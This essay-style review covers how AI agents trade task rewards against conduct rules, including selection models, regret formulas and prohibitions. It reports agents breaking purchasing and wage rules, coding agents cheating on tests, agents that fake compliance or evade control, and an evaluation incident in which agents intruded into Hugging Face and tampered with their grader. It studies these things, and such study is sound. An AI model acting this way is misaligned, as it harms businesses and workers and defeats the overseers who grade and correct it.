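A system that combines the preferences of several people or agents usually has to rely on what they report. Suppose three shops share a delivery service and would like 2, 3 and 7 deliveries a week. If the system takes the average, they get 4. The third shop can claim to want 16, which raises the average to exactly 7. Once the other two expect this, they have a reason to understate what they want, and the average no longer reflects what the shops need.

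Taking the median removes the incentive to lie, as long as each shop prefers a result closer to its own ideal. The median is 3 whether the third shop asks for 7 or 16. But the median doesn't reflect how much the result matters to each shop. Suppose each delivery above or below its ideal costs the third shop £100 a week and the other two £10 each. Moving from 3 deliveries to 7 would save the third shop £400 a week and cost the others £80 in total, but the median keeps the result at 3.

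Asking the shops how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate that too. The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gives people more influence over a rating when they put more weight on the value in question, so it could have this weakness if people know how it works. Economists' standard remedy is to charge each participant for the loss that its report causes the others. The third shop would pay £80 to get 7 deliveries, which is worthwhile if doing so really saves it £400. If each delivery is worth only £10 to it, claiming £100 each would save it £40 but cost it £80, so it does better to tell the truth.

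These charges require real money, so a rich participant can more easily get its way. Two shops that exaggerate together may also escape the charge, because neither report alone changes the result. Without payments, no general solution exists for choices that don't lie on a simple scale. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule can select any of three or more options, allows every possible ranking of them and doesn't use chance, either one participant always decides or someone can sometimes gain by lying.

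## Should trade-offs be fixed, learned or replaced by prohibitions?

The shop's owner can set weights for profit and fair dealing in advance, let the agent learn the trade-off from people's reactions, or forbid some actions outright. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these approaches in a model of selection, where an agent is copied only if it took the action its environment rewarded.

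### Why the best choice for one copy can end them all

Suppose a firm runs many copies of a buying agent, and each copy receives an invoice with a doubtful surcharge. A copy can dispute the surcharge, which saves money (the task action), or pay it as agreed (the conduct action). The firm then rewards the same action for every copy. It rewards disputing in 80% of rounds and paying in 20%. Each copy that chose the rewarded action produces two copies for the next round, and the others produce none.

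Here is what happens to 1,000 copies over five rounds, if four rulings favour disputing and one favours paying:

| Share of copies that dispute | Chance that one copy is rewarded | Copies after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 307 |
| 90% | 74% | 2,100 |
| 80% | 68% | 2,621 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |

Always disputing gives a single copy the best odds, but the first ruling for paying eliminates the whole population, which Brennan and colleagues call a lineage. With an 80/20 split between disputing and paying, a copy succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 after a ruling for disputing and shrinks to 0.4 of its size after a ruling for paying. No other split makes the lineage grow faster in the long run. Under J. L. Kelly's 1956 rule for gamblers, wealth likewise grows fastest when the gambler divides it among the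 possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

Growth regret measures how much growth a lineage loses by choosing a different split. If the environment rewards the task action with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the copies takes it, the regret per round is

$$R = p\,\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Each logarithm compares the best share for an action with the actual share, and the formula weights it by how often that action earns the reward. At $p$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.9, the lineage does slightly better than one with the 80/20 split after most rulings, but only half as well after a ruling for paying. Its regret is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.044. After five rounds, it is about 80% as large as the best lineage, which matches the table.

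When there are several kinds of situation, total regret is the average of their regrets, weighted by how often each kind arises. Regret is zero only when $f = p$ and infinite if the lineage rules out an action that the environment sometimes rewards. If people never reward the task action, $p$ is 0 and the best $f$ is also 0, so the formula covers absolute rules as well as trade-offs.

### Comparing the three policies

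A task-only policy always takes the task action. It grows fastest in a sandbox, meaning a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. But its lineage ends the first time conduct counts, so a high sandbox score isn't evidence that an agent will behave well afterwards.

A fixed linear policy weighs the task stakes, $u_T$, against the conduct stakes, $u_C$. Its probability of taking the task action is

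$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}$$

where the weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ never change. Brennan and colleagues tested this policy in an invented environment with 144 equally common situations, in which both kinds of stakes range from 0.25 to 3. In 60 of these, the conduct stakes are 2 or more and people never reward the task action. In the rest they reward it more often the more its stakes exceed the conduct stakes. A task-only lineage lasts 1.6 rounds here on average.

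The best fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, people never reward the task action, but the agent takes it 0.5% of the time at task stakes of 1, 29% at 3 and 97% at 5. Ignoring the task stakes would prevent this, but the agent would take the task action at most half the time, even where people almost always reward it, and its regret would rise from 0.074 to 0.32.

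The shop's weighted sum has the same weakness. Suppose forging a delivery note would cost the supplier £40, and the agent gives the supplier's losses a weight of 0.6. It won't forge the note to gain £20, but it will to gain £30. An agent should respond to the amount at stake when it haggles over a price, but not when it considers an action, such as forgery, that the owner wouldn't accept for any sum.

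The learned policy counts how often each action has earned a reward in each situation. If people have rewarded the task action $k$ times in $n$ rounds, the share of copies that takes it is

$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like a few imaginary rounds before the real ones. With both set to 1, the share starts at 50%. It reaches 79% after 80 rewards in 100 rounds, and falls to 0.7% after none in 139. The size of the task stakes doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger prize can't buy a violation. Only a change in what people reward can move the agent. When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

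The learned policy overtook the fixed policy after about 1,260 rounds. After 20,000 rounds, or about 139 per situation, its regret was 0.005, a fifteenth of the fixed policy's. But in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task action, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed policy did.

This comparison also gives the learned policy a separate number for each of the 144 situations, while the fixed policy has two weights for all of them. A designer who knew the right frequencies could write them into a fixed table and have no regret from the first round. The result is therefore a good argument for letting the trade-off vary with the situation, and for learning it when the designer doesn't know it. The learned policy defaults to 50% in new situations. Using experience from similar situations would work better, but the model doesn't specify how an agent learns which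 situations are similar.

### Do language-model agents have a price?

Brennan and colleagues propose testing whether violations increase when the value of the task rises but the rule and the agent's history stay the same. Existing experiments come close to this test but don't quite run it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that weighed a rule to use certified vendors against saving the company money, and openly justified their violations. An agent whose value function is a weighted sum would behave this way.

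*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gave eight models a cost target and tightened it until it implied a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid the illegal wage in 47% to 100% of final-phase cases, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. All eight obeyed the law in a control condition where the target did not change. Compliance dropped sharply within a single phase rather than gradually. A steep version of the linear policy could produce this drop, but it may also have happened because the last target was impossible to meet legally.

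*Instrumental Choices* (2026) points towards the second explanation. Violations were rare overall, and they increased more when a forbidden shortcut became more useful or indispensable than when the stakes rose. To prevent violations, an owner should therefore check that the agent can meet its targets honestly, whatever weights it has.

### How later training erodes learned conduct

Suppose people have rewarded honesty in all of the $n_H$ rounds where the agent could have forged a delivery note. The firm then trains it in a sandbox that rewards the forgery. After $n$ sandbox rounds, the share of copies that forge is

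$$f = \frac{\alpha + n}{\alpha + \beta + n_H + n}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1 and 100 honest rounds behind it, the share is 10% after 10 sandbox rounds and 50% after 100. The first forgery comes much sooner than the point where half the copies forge. If an inspector checks one copy per round, these are the numbers of sandbox rounds needed:

| Honest rounds before the sandbox | Until half the copies forge | Until a first forgery is more likely than not |
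|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The middle column grows in proportion to experience, but the last column grows only with the square root of experience, roughly as $\sqrt{2 n_H \ln 2}$. If the inspector watches 100 copies instead of one, the inspector will probably see a forgery by the fourth sandbox round, even after 1,000 honest rounds.

These figures assume that the agent never forgets. If each new round moves the share 10% of the way towards the latest reward, half the copies forge within seven sandbox rounds, however long the agent's honest history was. But forgetting also helps an agent recover quickly from a bad sandbox and follow an owner whose priorities change. Pitis's historical discounting involves the same compromise between keeping old preferences and following new ones.

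Studies of language models agree only in part with the counting model. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its earlier safety training. Adding safety examples is a promising remedy, though too many make the model refuse harmless requests. The counting model wouldn't predict this damage, because harmless examples don't reward a violation and each situation has its own counts. Real networks share parameters between situations, so what they lose depends on more than the number of contrary examples. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers leaves safety guardrails intact. That claim fits the counting model better, provided the tasks never reward breaking a rule.

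### Experiments with small networks

Brennan and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave like their counting formula. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. It took the two stakes as input and produced a probability of taking the task action. The networks trained on the 144 situations for 20,000 rounds with simulated human rewards, then for 3,000 rounds in a sandbox, or about 21 per situation. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

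They varied what the networks learned and what they remembered. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an agent more likely to repeat its own rewarded actions. Each kind trained either on the newest observation alone or on samples from its whole history, a technique called replay. The violation rates below cover the 60 situations where people never reward the task action:

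| Learner | Regret before the sandbox | Violations after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Counting formula | 0.005 | 13% |
| Predicts rewards, with replay | 0.001 | 12% |
| Predicts rewards, no replay | 0.13 | over 99% |
| REINFORCE, with replay | 1.1 | 0.01% or less |
| REINFORCE, no replay | 1.3 | 100% |

Only the prediction network with replay learned the human trade-offs, and it lost them in the sandbox at about the predicted speed. After 14, 139 and 1,389 rounds of human training per situation, it took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox rounds, respectively, before the network chose the task action half the time.

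The REINFORCE network with replay has very high regret but the best conduct. It learns to always take the action that has been rewarded more often, which is bad for a lineage under shared rulings. But after 139 rounds that rewarded good conduct and 21 that didn't, good conduct is still the action rewarded more often, so the network keeps choosing it. It would presumably switch if the sandbox lasted long enough. Low regret isn't the same as safety, since an owner who cares more about violations than about growth would prefer this network despite its regret.

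Another test used task stakes of 6, twice the highest in training, and conduct stakes of 2.5. The prediction networks took the task action 8% to 9% of the time and the REINFORCE networks 69% to 83%. One prediction network without replay received an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task action. Its rate rose to 43%, with runs ranging from 13% to 96%, so marking where a rule applies doesn't guarantee that a network will follow it under new conditions.

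### When a prohibition is better

The learned policy never quite stops breaking a rule, because its formula never reaches zero. Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a strong starting belief. The value of $\beta$ is the number of imaginary rounds in which people rewarded conduct, and a prohibition is an infinite $\beta$. These are the results over 139 encounters with the situation:

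| $\beta$ | Rule right: expected violations by one copy | Rule right: chance that 100 copies survive if one violation ends the deployment | Rule mistaken: chance that 100 copies survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

In the last column, people reward the supposedly forbidden action in 5% of encounters, and the deployment ends if no copy takes the action during such an encounter. A deployment under a prohibition therefore lasts 20 encounters on average.

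A prohibition makes the most sense when a single violation would end the deployment and the designer is sure the rule is right. A ban on forging documents meets both conditions if one forgery would get the whole service shut down. "Never withhold payment" is a worse rule because it would make the agent pay even a supplier that ships substandard goods. It is better to forbid forgery and let the agent learn from experience how to handle doubtful invoices.

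The table's last column probably exaggerates the danger of a mistaken rule, because businesses rarely scrap every agent that turns down a profitable action. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues let copies that refuse a rewarded task keep some of their offspring. If they keep half, always refusing is the best policy as long as people reward the task at most half the time, so the "mistaken" prohibition in the table would be correct.

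This variation also allows a prohibition that the agent can revise. The agent estimates how often people reward the action and never takes it while the estimate is at or below one half. After 100 honest rounds, such an agent commits no violations in 100 sandbox rounds, whereas the ordinary learner is likely to commit one within 12. The agent with the revisable prohibition can still drop it if the evidence against it keeps growing, but a long enough sandbox could mislead this agent too.

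A prohibition in a language model's prompt leaves the prohibited action available, but it can still work very well. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted their specification. Five models had cheated in 88% of the relevant episodes. After the researchers added one sentence stating which goal had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. The true rate may not be zero, since an agent that cheats 1% of the time would have about a 6% chance of never cheating in 280 episodes. In 279 of the episodes, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict, an option that Brennan and colleagues' two-action model leaves out.

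### Learned dispositions with a hard limit

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue on philosophical grounds that agents should learn how to behave. In their view, fixed rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and don't create lasting habits, while a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to game it. They want agents to acquire virtues, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty, partly by watching imperfect but decent examples. A tester would change the agent's partners or reward dishonesty, and see whether the disposition lasts.

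One method they recommend subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its behaviour differs from a virtuous template:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the template pays suppliers 90% of the time, $\lambda$ is 5 and the shop gains $g$ by withholding payment, the agent's best probability of paying is $0.9 - g/10$. It pays 80% of the time when $g$ is 1, 40% when $g$ is 5 and never when $g$ is 9. A large enough gain can therefore override a disposition trained this way, just as it can override a fixed weight.

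Ghasemi and Crowley propose first applying a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints, then choosing between a virtue-based policy and one that weighs outcomes. Brennan and colleagues also want prohibitions for a few settled matters, with learning for the rest, so the two proposals are closer than their starting points suggest. Ghasemi and Crowley ran no experiments, and they admit that choosing the template and the penalty is hard in complex tasks.

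### How far the selection model applies

The 80/20 split is best only because one ruling applies to every copy. If each shop ruled independently, 80% of the copies disputing the surcharge would survive each round, and always disputing would be best. If half the rounds had a common ruling and half separate ones, it would be best for about 88% of copies to dispute. A platform-wide policy resembles a common ruling, while ordinary customer reviews are closer to separate ones.

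The result also depends on unrewarded copies leaving no offspring. If a copy that breaks a rule keeps 10% of its offspring, the best share of task actions rises from 80% to 89%. If it keeps 20% or more, always taking the task action is best, so weak penalties can produce a population that ignores the rule even though people still reward conduct in a fifth of rounds.

A deeper problem is that agents learn what the environment rewards, whether or not it is right. If reviewers unknowingly approve a tenth of all forgeries, the learned policy will forge a tenth of the time. If all the rewards come from the shop and its supplier, the policy may learn to fix prices, since the customers this harms have no influence on the rewards. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds in a related model that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour agents that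 only appear to comply, or that evade control. It also finds that good conduct established by restrictions can erode once the restrictions end.

Brennan and colleagues assume that agents can't influence the ruling, so their model can't represent some of the behaviour in the motivating example they open with. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't show where the agents' behaviour came from.

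Nobody has yet shown that deployed language models follow these formulas. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that trains an open-weight model on human judgments and then in a sandbox, and also in the reverse order. They would vary the length of each phase, whether training replays old examples, and how much the task is worth. Until someone runs the experiment, their figures for how many honest rounds offset a given amount of sandbox training apply only to the counting formula and to networks with two inputs.
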